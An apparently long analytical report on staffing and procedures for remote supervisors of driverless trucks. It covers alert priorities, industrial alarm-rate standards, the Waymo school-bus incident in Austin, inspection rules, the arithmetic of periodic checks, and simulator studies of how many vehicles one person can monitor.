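When its staff are overloaded, the robotaxi company Zoox can bring in more people, transfer sessions to another center or make fewer vehicles available. A trucking company can hold departures at its terminals, but trucks already on the highway may be hours from their destinations and will keep sending requests.

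### Priority, acknowledgment and escalation

Supervisors need to know which alert to answer first. Aurora treats its internal procedures as confidential, so the table shows one reasonable order for trucks:

| Priority | Examples | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | A collision; smoke; a truck stopped in a traffic lane | An experienced supervisor, immediately |
| Medium | A moving truck that needs advice about an obstacle ahead; a truck on a narrow shoulder | The next available supervisor |
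| Low | A truck waiting safely off the highway | A supervisor with no more urgent work |

The order of alerts has to change with the situation. A truck stopped on a wide shoulder may be a low priority at first and a higher one an hour later, when darkness falls. Messages that need no action, such as a report that a lens is clean again, should go in a log without interrupting anyone. This follows the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics*, which defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act.

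When a supervisor acknowledges an alert, colleagues know that somebody has taken responsibility for it. The truck may still be waiting for help, so the display should show separately whether the alert has been acknowledged and whether the truck has received help. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time, the software should pass it to another supervisor and then to a shift manager.

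A case can also go to someone with more training. Waymo's Event Response Team deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents.

If a Waymo car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can also prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo said that agents had done this only in training. Aurora's trucks have no remote controls, so if the ADS cannot move a truck out of a lane, a crew has to go to the truck.

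### How many alerts are too many

Refineries and chemical plants have measured alarm rates for decades. Two widely used references are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The guide first came out in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, and lists one or two as manageable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is commonly called a flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering says that operators may be able to answer ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for a short time and only if the alarms are simple.

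*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the recommended alarm rate, and roughly another quarter were in the manageable range.

The guidance also covers what share of alarms should be urgent. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives an example in which about 80% of alarms are low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a control room marks half of its truck alerts as urgent, supervisors can no longer use the label to choose between them.

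These figures apply only partly to trucks, because they count alarms and not the work each one causes. When requests arrive every ten minutes, they fill a fifth of a supervisor's time if each takes two minutes, and all of it if each takes ten. A plant operator also works with the same equipment every day, while a supervisor may have to understand a different road with each request.

A truck that has reached a safe place can often wait for an answer, whereas some alarms in industrial plants give the operator only minutes to prevent damage or an automatic shutdown. Truck supervisors might therefore cope with a rate of alerts that would be unsafe in a plant, provided the trucks wait somewhere safe and the urgent alerts stand out.

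The flood measure is the most useful part of the guidance for a control room. At one request every ten minutes, a supervisor receives 72 in a 12-hour shift. If 20 of those arrive within ten minutes during a storm, the average for the shift stays the same, but the supervisor has far more work in those ten minutes than one person can do. Companies should therefore record the number of requests in their busiest ten minutes as well as the average.

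### A wrong answer about a school bus

Aurora's safety requirement covers requests that nobody answers. A wrong answer is a different hazard because it can cause a safely stopped vehicle to start moving.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"

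An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave that answer.

The car had initially done the right thing, and the violation came after an answer from the person who was supposed to make it safer. The case supports Rudin and colleagues' advice that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks.

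Waymo's other school-bus violations may have had causes besides wrong answers. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix software that could let them pass a stopped bus after first slowing or stopping. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining in November 2026 whether it had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

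The wording of the question may also matter. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines a question about the vehicle with one about its lights. An agent who recognizes the bus but cannot see the lights has no good way to answer yes or no. Asking the questions separately and offering "I can't tell" as an answer would reduce the risk of a wrong answer. If the agent can't tell, the car should stay where it is.

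### Which bad advice the ADS can reject

Companies often point out that the ADS can refuse unsafe suggestions. Waymo describes a car that waited to take an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist, so avoiding a collision did not depend on the agent's judgment.

The Austin car was in a different position because its request was about the signals, and the agent's answer supplied the fact it needed to check. In general, an ADS can test advice against information from another source, but it has little protection against a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

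| Bad advice | Can the ADS reject it? |
|---|---|
| A path through a barrier or another vehicle | Yes, if its sensors detect the obstacle |
| A turn too tight for the trailer | Yes, if it knows the trailer's dimensions |
| A detour under a low bridge | Only if its map includes the bridge's height or its sensors can measure it |
| "The officer is waving you through" | Usually not, if it asked because it could not interpret the gesture |
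| "That object is an empty box" | Usually not, if its sensors cannot tell what the object is |
| "The road beyond the cones is open" | Not until its sensors can see that the road is closed |

These errors are more likely to leave a truck stuck than a car. If a supervisor sends a tractor-trailer down the wrong frontage road, it may be unable to turn around where a car usually could. The ADS cannot always predict this from the part of the road its sensors detect.

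For answers with serious consequences, a company could ask a second supervisor to reply without seeing the first answer. If each supervisor is wrong once in 200 such questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 40,000. In practice, both would be wrong more often than that because they would be watching the same video, and glare or a blocked camera could mislead them both. A second opinion is still worthwhile before a truck drives past a school bus or through an emergency scene, where waiting a few more seconds usually does little harm.

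Companies respond differently when a remote agent makes a mistake. Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining. May Mobility builds a simulation of the event for training and counsels the agent. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its software or procedures. Retraining helps if the agent misunderstood a rule, but if the picture was unclear or the question was confusing, the next agent is likely to make the same mistake.

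Senator Markey asked the companies to describe every recorded crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility called the details confidential, and Aurora replied that its specialists do not operate the trucks. Aurora did not say whether a specialist has ever given a truck bad advice, or whether the truck followed it.

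## What supervisors check between alerts

A truck can raise an alert only about a problem it has detected, so supervisors also have to check trucks that seem to be running normally. These checks can find faults that trigger no alert, slow deterioration that has not yet reached an alert threshold, and patterns that appear only when supervisors compare several trucks.

### Inspection and release

Drivers of conventional trucks inspect them before each trip, and officers may inspect them again at a weigh station with the driver's help. In 2022 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets the inspection procedures that officers use across North America, approved a separate program for driverless trucks. Under this program, the trucking company's own employees inspect the trucks after completing a 40-hour course and an exam. The company must repair any truck or trailer that fails.

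Under the procedure that CVSA (2025) presented in September, an inspector examines the tractor and trailer before departure, and neither may have any defect. The company uploads the result to a CVSA database before the truck enters a public road. An inspector must examine the truck again within 24 hours, and it must again be free of defects. Each repeat inspection starts a new 24-hour period. The 24 hours run from the upload, so a company that uploads late lengthens the actual time between inspections.

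The standard has ten sections on the vehicle and one on securing cargo (CVSA, 2024), so it covers the trailer, where the truck's own fault detection is likely to be weakest. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an inspection takes 30 to 40 minutes, so inspecting every truck in a fleet of 200 once a day would take 100 to 133 hours. CVSA had certified only 68 inspectors by June 2025. Inspectors must complete 32 inspections a year to stay certified (CVSA, 2023), and one at a busy terminal could do that many in a few days.

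A truck with a valid inspection may bypass weigh stations while its ADS is engaged. Officers stop it only if they see an imminent hazard, a traffic violation or a size or weight violation, although they can also make random inspections at terminals. In September 2026, the weigh-station bypass company PrePass began sending Kodiak's inspection results to officers in Texas and Louisiana, according to The Trucker's *PrePass, Kodiak AI collaborate to advance safe, scalable driverless trucking nationwide*. That same month, Lockridge (2026) reported in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the FMCSA was still developing its proposed federal rules on inspecting and maintaining automated trucks.

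Bypassing weigh stations saves time but removes a chance for an outsider to notice a fault during the trip. The decision to release the truck therefore matters more, since the terminal is the last place with tools and mechanics at hand. *Unlocking the full potential of self-driving vehicles* (Anderson, 2022) describes an Aurora tool that collects inspection records, updates the driving software and clears trucks for their trips. A good release tool would also check the trailer's number against the inspection record, in case someone switched trailers after the inspection.

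### Brief checks on the road

Rudin and colleagues suggest that supervisors periodically check whether each vehicle is working as expected. They compare this to the way airline pilots regularly check that the autopilot is following the flight plan.

A brief check of a truck might cover its position on the route and in its lane, any open warnings and the view from the rear cameras. The supervisor could spot smoke, a flapping strap or an open trailer door. Anderson said supervisors using Aurora's software would also hear the sound the truck picks up, which could help them notice an air leak or a damaged tire. He gave a health alert, an unusual sight on the road and a nearby point of interest as examples of what would trigger a session, but did not mention a routine timer.

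Rudin and colleagues propose that vehicles send fewer video frames per second during normal driving to save data. A still image can show an open door, but a supervisor needs smooth video to see a trailer sway, so the software should raise the frame rate when a check begins.

A supervisor cannot see every fault. Rear cameras may show a dragging brake only once it smokes, and a lidar whose distance readings are slightly wrong looks the same on video as one that works.

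### How long a silent fault lasts

Suppose a supervisor checks each truck once every T minutes and every check finds any fault that is present. A fault can then go undetected for anywhere from almost no time to nearly T minutes, depending on how soon the next check comes. If faults are equally likely to start at any moment, the average delay before detection is T/2 minutes.

If each check takes 20 seconds, checking 100 trucks takes 2,000 seconds. Checking every truck every 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, therefore takes about 1.1 people working without a pause. Covering day and night takes 4.4 employees working 42 hours a week each. With this schedule, a problem that triggers no alert goes unnoticed for an average of 15 minutes, during which a truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 16 miles.

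Real checks miss some faults. If each check has a probability p of finding a fault, it takes 1/p checks on average. The first comes after T/2 on average, and each further check adds T:

average delay = T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T = T × (1/p − 1/2)

At p = 0.5 the average delay is 1.5T, three times as long as with perfect checks.

| Time between checks | People needed for 100 trucks | Average delay if checks find every fault | Average delay if each check finds half |
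|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.7 | 2.5 minutes (3 miles) | 7.5 minutes (8 miles) |
| 15 minutes | 2.2 | 7.5 minutes (8 miles) | 22.5 minutes (24 miles) |
| 30 minutes | 1.1 | 15 minutes (16 miles) | 45 minutes (49 miles) |
| 60 minutes | 0.6 | 30 minutes (33 miles) | 90 minutes (98 miles) |

A company could use the same labor for fewer, longer checks. A 40-second check every hour takes the same total time as a 20-second check every half-hour. If the 20-second check finds half of all faults, the 40-second check has to find more than 80% to reduce the average delay before a fault is found.

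The formula assumes that a fault missed at one check has the same chance of being found at the next, which is often untrue. If half of all faults are plainly visible on camera and the other half never appear, a single check still finds 50% of faults. Supervisors find the visible faults after 15 minutes on average but never find the others, however often they check.

Most checks will find nothing. If a truck develops one silent fault in 10,000 hours of driving and is checked twice an hour, supervisors make about 20,000 checks for each fault. At 20 seconds a check, that takes about 111 hours. A person who did nothing else would find a fault about once in nine 12-hour shifts, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

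### Checking more often where risk is higher

With a fixed interval, supervisors check a truck fresh from a clean inspection as often as one that has just lost a backup computer. It makes sense to check trucks more often after a repair, a new software release or a warning that cleared by itself, but this leaves less time to check the others.

Suppose 20 of the 100 trucks are four times as likely as the rest to develop a silent fault. The two groups then produce equal numbers of faults. The table compares three ways of using the same 200 perfect checks an hour:

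| Policy | Interval for the 20 riskier trucks | Interval for the other 80 | Average delay per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all trucks equally often | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Check riskier trucks twice as often | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Check riskier trucks four times as often | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 15 minutes |

Checking trucks in proportion to their risk gives the same average delay as checking them all equally often, because the longer wait on the 80 lower-risk trucks cancels the benefit. The average delay is shortest when trucks are checked in proportion to the square root of their risk, which in this example means checking the higher-risk trucks twice as often as the others.

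The gain is larger when risk is concentrated in a few trucks. If five trucks had 100 times the fault rate of the others, checking them ten times as often would cut the average delay from 15 minutes to about five. Risk should also include the harm a fault could do, so a truck carrying a heavy load down a long hill should get more checks than others with the same fault rate.

Location can matter as much as the truck's condition. Rudin and colleagues propose a database of places where incidents often occur, built automatically from the day's events and from staff reports. The software would prompt a supervisor to watch a vehicle more closely as it approached one of these places. If the vehicle then needed help, the supervisor would already know the scene. Supervisors could also study a map of the places at the start of a shift.

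Prompting supervisors to watch trucks at listed places works only if the list stays short. If 100 trucks each pass one listed place an hour and a supervisor watches each for a minute, the work takes 1.7 people. Places should come off the list when the reason for listing them is gone, or supervisors will start to ignore the prompts. A work zone that opened this morning won't be on the list until something has gone wrong there or someone has reported it.

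### Trends across days and trucks

Software can look for slow changes much more cheaply than a person watching video can. The separate monitor that Rudin and colleagues recommend flags, for instance, a drifting sensor before it goes outside acceptable limits. Part of the analysis can run in the operations center, which leaves more of the truck's computing power for driving.

The same idea works for ordinary parts. Suppose a tire starts at 105 pounds per square inch and loses 2 pounds a day, and the truck raises an alert at 90. The alert comes after more than a week, when the truck may be far from a terminal. Someone who reviews the trend after four days can have the tire repaired in the yard.

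Supervisors can compare data across trucks to find problems that one truck's data would not show. If 19 trucks record an overpass in the same spot and a twentieth records it 10 centimeters to the left, the twentieth truck probably has a drifting sensor. If all 20 trucks' measurements suddenly differ from the map, the map is more likely to be wrong. A supervisor who handles one truck's request at a time could easily miss both patterns.

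Vehicles can send only part of their data during a trip. They generate terabytes in a few hours, according to Rudin and colleagues, and usually upload their full logs over a wired connection at the depot. Analysts then look for hard braking, swerving and near misses. Rudin and colleagues suggest detecting some of these events on board, so that control room staff learn of unexpected behavior while they can still respond.

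They also warn against combining results from different software releases. Suppose trucks on an old release brake hard 90 times in 90,000 miles, and trucks on a new one do so 30 times in 10,000. The combined rate is 1.2 hard brakes per 1,000 miles, barely above the old release's rate of 1.0. The new release's rate is 3.0, which is a good reason to investigate before installing it on more trucks.

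The company can also use post-trip reviews to measure how well the road checks work. When mechanics find a dragging brake at the terminal, the company can look up when the wheel began to heat and how many checks missed it. After enough such cases, it can replace the guessed value of p with a measured one. This value will probably be too high, because it will not count faults that the mechanics also miss.

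### Handing over a shift

Aurora's trucks take about 15 hours from Fort Worth to Phoenix, and its specialists work 12-hour shifts, so every such trip spans at least one shift change. Open alerts stay on the screen when a supervisor goes home, but the software doesn't record the supervisor's suspicions. If a supervisor noticed a slightly warm wheel and meant to check it again in an hour, the next supervisor sees only a truck with no alerts.

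Rudin and colleagues recommend keeping a single log of events, the people involved and the tasks that still need attention. Notes scattered across several chat channels are easier to lose or misunderstand. The outgoing team should also brief the incoming one on vehicle behavior, weather, road conditions and software problems.

One proposed model for shift handovers is NASA's space shuttle mission control, where shifts overlapped for an hour and each outgoing controller briefed a successor at their workstation. Incoming support staff then briefed the main controllers over a voice channel that others could hear. Repeating the information aloud showed whether the incoming staff had understood it and let colleagues correct mistakes.

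Overlapping 12-hour shifts by an hour adds about 8% to labor costs. A ten-minute overlap and a good log could be enough for a control room with few trucks. Someone has to keep answering requests during the briefing, and Rudin and colleagues suggest using spare staff for this.

### Which faults can wait for a check

Engineers can decide how to look for a fault by comparing the time it takes to become dangerous with the longest time it could go unnoticed. The average delay is the wrong figure to use. With a check every 30 minutes, a fault could go unnoticed for up to 30 minutes even with a perfect supervisor, and for longer if checks are missed.

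| Time until the fault is dangerous | Examples | Suitable way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A tire blowout; a brake failure | Automatic detection and response on the truck |
| Minutes | A dragging brake that is heating up; an electrical fire | Automatic alert; a road check finds it too late or by luck |
| Hours | A slow tire leak; a strap working loose | Automatic alert where a sensor exists; otherwise frequent road checks |
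| Days or weeks | Worn brake linings; a drifting sensor | Inspection and trend review |

When a sensor can measure a fault, software can detect it far faster than people could on any practical schedule of checks. Rudin and colleagues say that an update every ten seconds may be enough to track a vehicle's health. If software examines each update, it detects an abnormal reading after an average of five seconds, during which a truck going 65 miles an hour travels about 145 meters.

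Road checks are most useful for faults that develop over hours, show up on camera and have no sensor, such as a loose strap. They are a poor way to catch brake fires, and a company that relies on them for that needs a temperature sensor. If supervisors keep finding the same kind of fault by eye, engineers should build an automatic alert for it so that supervisors can use the checks to look for problems that nobody thought to measure.

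## How much one person can attend to

A supervisor who has made thousands of checks without finding a fault will probably look less carefully at the next one. An hour later, the same supervisor may have requests from three trucks to answer at once. A staffing plan has to allow for both situations.

Four limits affect how many trucks one person can cover. People become less vigilant when they watch for something rare. They need time to build situation awareness, that is, to understand what is around a truck, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Switching from one truck to another takes extra time. When requests arrive faster than a supervisor can handle them, some have to wait. Most of the evidence on these limits comes from simulators, short sessions and people who do not supervise vehicles for a living.

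### Too little to do

Watching a machine that almost always works is tiring, even though it takes little effort. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a study of drivers in automated cars, cites earlier findings of sleepiness, mind wandering and reduced vigilance after as little as 15 minutes. Those results may not apply in a control room, where a supervisor can stand up or talk to a colleague but does not feel the truck move and faces no danger in a crash.

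Declining vigilance makes periodic checks less useful. If a supervisor checks each truck every 30 minutes and spots 80% of silent faults at each check, such a fault goes unnoticed for 22.5 minutes on average. If tiredness cuts that share to 50%, the average doubles to 45 minutes, even though the supervisor still makes every check on time.

Railways face a similar problem when drivers start to supervise trains that mostly drive themselves. *D32.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research program, includes an analysis of this change in Sweden. The analysis found that drivers become more exposed to fatigue, boredom, loss of skill and underload (too little work to hold their attention). The analysis was a desk study, so it identifies these risks but does not measure them.

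Bored people look for something else to do. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, cite a train controller in Bad Aibling, Germany, who played a game on his phone while on duty. Two trains collided on a single-track line, and 12 people died.

Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in its supervisors' workspace. Limiting devices reduces distraction, but conversation may help people stay awake. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* tested this idea by having a voice assistant talk to some of its 40 participants near the end of a 50-minute automated drive. In a control room, useful work such as periodic checks and trend reviews is a better remedy for boredom than conversation, provided the supervisor can drop it when a truck sends a request.

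### The Coventry study

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise have ranged from two to 12, partly because many experiments asked people to both watch vehicles and help them. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested only the watching. At Coventry University in England, 24 participants watched simulated driverless cars in a suburban setting modeled on Coventry. They looked for cars that had become stuck or had stopped driving themselves, and passed each one to an imaginary second operator.

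In Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. The cars were video recordings, all shown on one 50-inch screen. A timer showed how long a car had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason it had stopped. A video's border turned amber once the car had been stationary for 10 seconds, and red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

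The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, usually for ordinary reasons such as a traffic light. Bogg and Birrell mixed in longer stops, which they called "call dilemmas", to make participants consider calling for help. For example, a car might request assistance or remain stopped after the light turned green. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average, and each car had about one every ten minutes. The researchers measured performance, perceived workload and situation awareness. For each number of cars, the table gives the number of call dilemmas calculated from this rate and the main result reported.

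| Cars watched | Call dilemmas in 15 minutes | Average time between them | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 200 seconds | Some participants intervened too often |
| 5 | 7.5 | 120 seconds | Highest situation awareness |
| 7 | 10.5 | 86 seconds | Monitoring about as good as with five |
| 9 | 13.5 | 67 seconds | Accounts differ |

The researchers tested only odd numbers of cars, so the best number could also be four or six.

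Coventry University reported an average response time of 13 seconds in its press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). In that time, participants only decided whether to call someone else. In real operation, the car would wait longer because the second operator would then have to understand the scene and solve the problem.

Coventry University said performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, but Bogg and Birrell wrote in their paper's abstract that participants could manage temporary surges of up to nine without significant degradation. Both statements could be true if performance fell but the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers chose 24 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing one. A person might manage nine cars briefly, but a control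 room should not plan on that number for a whole shift.

With three cars, participants tended to micromanage, calling for help that a car did not need. Across all events, the longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83). When Bogg and Birrell removed the amber border from some events, participants intervened more often, both when a car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems, but the border had apparently reassured participants that the system had registered the stop.

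Participants mostly followed the cars' messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a car sent a request for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is sensible if the messages are right, but people who rely on them may miss the faults that a vehicle does not report, which continuous monitoring is supposed to catch.

### Why five cars does not mean five trucks

The Coventry result applies to people who watch every vehicle all the time. A supervisor in an event-driven control room doesn't watch this way, so the number of videos a person can follow does not limit the number of trucks on the road.

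The amount of work per vehicle also differs greatly. Five Coventry cars produced about 30 call dilemmas an hour. If a highway truck sent one request every five hours, 150 trucks would produce as many. One person might still be unable to supervise 150 trucks, because the Coventry participants handed every problem to someone else, while a truck supervisor has to solve it. The limit could therefore be well above five trucks or, during a difficult storm, below five.

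Every event in the experiment also involved a stationary car, whereas a truck's dangerous silent faults often develop while it is moving. A dragging brake or a loose strap would not have started the timer. More than half of the unnecessary interventions occurred while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers, which freight trucks do not do.

The study is more relevant to a company that assigns people to watch trucks continuously, perhaps during the first weeks on a new route. Such a company could reasonably start by testing five to seven trucks per person. Coventry University made a stronger claim, announcing that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles. But participants watched recordings of cars that couldn't crash, so the experiment measured how people paid attention, not how safe the arrangement would be on a road.

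### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

A supervisor who opens a request must first find out what is happening. Schrank and colleagues use Mica Endsley's widely cited model, which divides situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and predicting. At a highway closure, a supervisor has to see the cones, understand that they lead onto the frontage road, and predict whether a long trailer can follow them. A mistake at one step will probably lead to a mistake at the next.

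A truck driver builds an understanding of the situation over the miles before a road closure, but a remote supervisor has to build it from camera images in seconds. Delays, narrow views and poor video make this harder. A supervisor who answers quickly may have approved a turn without checking the trailer.

At a prototype workplace built at the German Aerospace Center, Schrank and colleagues measured how long people took to handle requests from a simulated shuttle bus. The 34 participants were aged 23 to 31 and had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires of remote supervisors. They handled one request at a time, and in some trials they also did a memory task that represented other work. In this task, they heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that.

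| Request | Time to accept it | Time to complete it | Time to complete it with the harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a puddle is safe to cross | 7.1 seconds | 33.4 seconds | 34.0 seconds |
| Draw a path around a parked vehicle | 7.6 seconds | 50.8 seconds | 54.3 seconds |
| Choose a detour around a closed road | 6.4 seconds | 46.3 seconds | 54.1 seconds |

Even the simplest request took participants about half a minute after they accepted it. These times include understanding the scene and working through the steps on the screen. A real supervisor would probably need longer, because participants had practiced all three situations and then encountered each one three times.

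The memory task did not slow participants in accepting requests. They took almost seven seconds longer to complete requests with the harder version of the task than with the easier one (p < 0.001), but the difference between the harder version and no memory task was not statistically significant. Practice may have hidden part of the effect, since every participant did the trials without the memory task first. In a control room, then, a fast acknowledgment does not show that a busy supervisor can also finish the work quickly.

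Participants also rated their own situation awareness with a questionnaire that calculates a score from three parts:

score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

With the harder memory task, the average score fell by 1.65 points on a scale from −5 to 13. Some of this fall comes from the formula, because the memory task increases the demand on attention, which lowers the score even if a participant understands the road just as well as before.

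People can also be wrong about how aware they are. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers rated their awareness higher when the car drove itself than when they drove. Yet they traveled farther before reacting to hazards when the car drove itself. A company should test what its supervisors know, such as by blanking the screen and asking which lane the nearest car was in.

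In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people watch for hazards around automated ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their awareness higher with cues they could feel than with visual cues alone, and the tactile cues did not add to their workload. A vibrating alert could help a supervisor whose eyes are on another truck, but the awareness scores were participants' ratings of themselves.

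### Switching between trucks

Switching from one truck to another takes effort, because the supervisor has to stop thinking about the first truck's situation and work out what is happening with the second. When returning to the first truck, the supervisor has to remember what it needed and check what has changed.

Suppose two trucks each need 60 seconds of a supervisor's work, and switching between them takes 10 seconds. If the supervisor finishes the first request before starting the second, the requests are done after 60 and 130 seconds. If the supervisor alternates every 20 seconds, they are done after 140 and 170 seconds, so both trucks wait longer. Finishing one request first is usually better, unless the other is urgent or the first truck is busy carrying out an instruction.

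*Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator study by researchers from the Swedish research institute RISE and the truck maker Scania. Fifteen Scania employees each looked after ten automated trucks that ran between two freight hubs. Most participants developed automated or remotely operated vehicles, and only one worked as a control room operator.

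In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants kept the trucks evenly spaced and dealt with five events. In one, a bathtub blocked part of the road, and the truck sent a request to cross the lane marking to get past it. In another, a truck with a failing sensor slowed to 30 kilometers an hour, and the participant had to start a safe stop. Two events required remote driving, which Aurora's trucks do not allow.

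Andersson and colleagues expected that switching between overseeing the fleet, assisting a truck and driving one would take effort. But participants described the switches as a natural part of the job and said their workload came from solving the problems. This is useful evidence of how the work felt, but the study did not report how much time or accuracy participants lost when they switched, and people often do not notice such losses.

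Several participants also missed incoming alarms. Alarms appeared in a banner at the top of the screen, which disappeared after a few seconds so that it would not distract people from their work. Each alarm stayed in a list until they acknowledged or cleared it. Participants wanted the system to indicate when an alarm was important enough to interrupt their work.

Several participants thought they could easily oversee ten trucks as long as nothing else needed attention, but they were less confident about handling problems with several trucks at once. Because every participant had ten trucks, the study cannot show whether five or twenty would have worked better. Some participants also mentioned being bored, even though the session was short and they were telling the researchers their thoughts throughout. A supervisor alone at a desk at night would have less to keep them alert.

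### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated vehicles through highway roadworks. One to four vehicles requested help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. They could guide one vehicle at a time while watching a second.

The study compared three ways of guiding a vehicle: choosing from paths it suggested, clicking a series of waypoints, and drawing a path with the mouse. At the normal zoom level, each vehicle needed at least three choices, seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn paths. Four vehicles therefore needed at least 12 inputs, or one every ten seconds, when participants chose from suggested paths, and at least 40, or one every three seconds, when they drew the paths.

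As the number of vehicles grew, vehicles waited longer for attention and participants missed more requests, especially when they had to draw paths for four vehicles. Average workload ratings on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The biggest increase came with the second request, when participants first had to divide their attention.

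Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. Participants were more satisfied with one request (−0.86) than with two (0.47), since lower scores are better on the scale used. Colley and colleagues wrote that participants were most satisfied with two, but they appear to have misread their scale. The results on missed requests and waiting times are a better basis for a limit.

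A supervisor who can handle at most three requests at once may be able to supervise more than three trucks. Three simultaneous requests might come from ten trucks in a storm or from 200 on an ordinary day. How often requests overlap depends on how frequently trucks send them and how long each one takes to handle.

How vehicles request help can therefore matter as much as a supervisor's ability. A truck that proposes a good path gives the supervisor less to do, so the same person can help more trucks. But the participants only had to choose between workable paths. If the proposed path is wrong, the supervisor has to notice the mistake and find another solution, which takes longer and is hardest when other trucks are waiting.

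Poorly connected software can also add work. In a Dutch simulation that Europe's Rail reported, automated trains increased traffic controllers' workload because information from the trains did not fit the controllers' existing systems and procedures. A truck supervisor who has to copy a location from one program into another has the same problem.

### Twelve-hour shifts

None of the four main experiments tested people for anywhere near as long as Aurora's 12-hour day and night shifts.

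| Study | Participants | Task | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogg and Birrell | 24 experienced drivers with limited monitoring experience | Watch three to nine simulated cars | Four 15-minute trials |
| Andersson and colleagues | 15 Scania employees | Oversee and help ten simulated trucks | About 1.5 hours |
| Schrank and colleagues | 34 people with technical qualifications | Answer one simulated request at a time | About 2.5 hours, including training and questionnaires |
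| Colley and colleagues | 23 people new to remote control | Answer one to four simulated requests at once | About 80 minutes, in trials of up to two minutes |

Colley and colleagues pointed out that their participants were alert and refreshed, so the results are weak evidence of how well people supervise in the eleventh hour of a night shift. Trained supervisors might do better than novices at first, since they know the software and the roads, but training doesn't prevent fatigue.

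Research on shift work in other industries generally links nights and long shifts to more errors and accidents. Long-haul trucks that run around the clock need supervisors in the hours before dawn, when people are sleepiest. On a quiet night, supervisors are bored as well as tired. But 12-hour shifts need only two handovers a day, compared with three for eight-hour shifts, and information can be lost at each handover.

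Aurora's supervisors have 12 hours between shifts, two more than federal rules require for truck drivers. During a shift, they can step away for a few minutes without stopping a truck. Interiano said they get lunch and other breaks and must leave their workstation completely each time. He did not say how long the breaks are or how long a supervisor may work without one.

When a supervisor takes a break, someone else has to cover their trucks. If two supervisors share 20 trucks, the ratio is 1:10, but it becomes 1:20 while one of them is at lunch. A company that plans for 1:10 needs either a third person to cover breaks or supervisors who can each handle 20 trucks.

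Aurora trains its supervisors in managing fatigue, offers time off for it and prohibits retaliation against people who report it. May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are well rested, and a manager assesses whether they can work that day. These measures can keep an exhausted person from starting a shift, but they are less likely to identify someone who becomes tired halfway through it, particularly if asking to stop would leave a colleague with all the trucks.

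Recent research with professional operators has not filled this gap. Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) describes tests in which train drivers from the Dutch railway company NS moved a train remotely and answered questions about their workload, but they were not supervising several vehicles. The Technical University of Munich's *Teleoperations Control Center* describes a simulator at the university for studying supervision ratios, workload and handovers.

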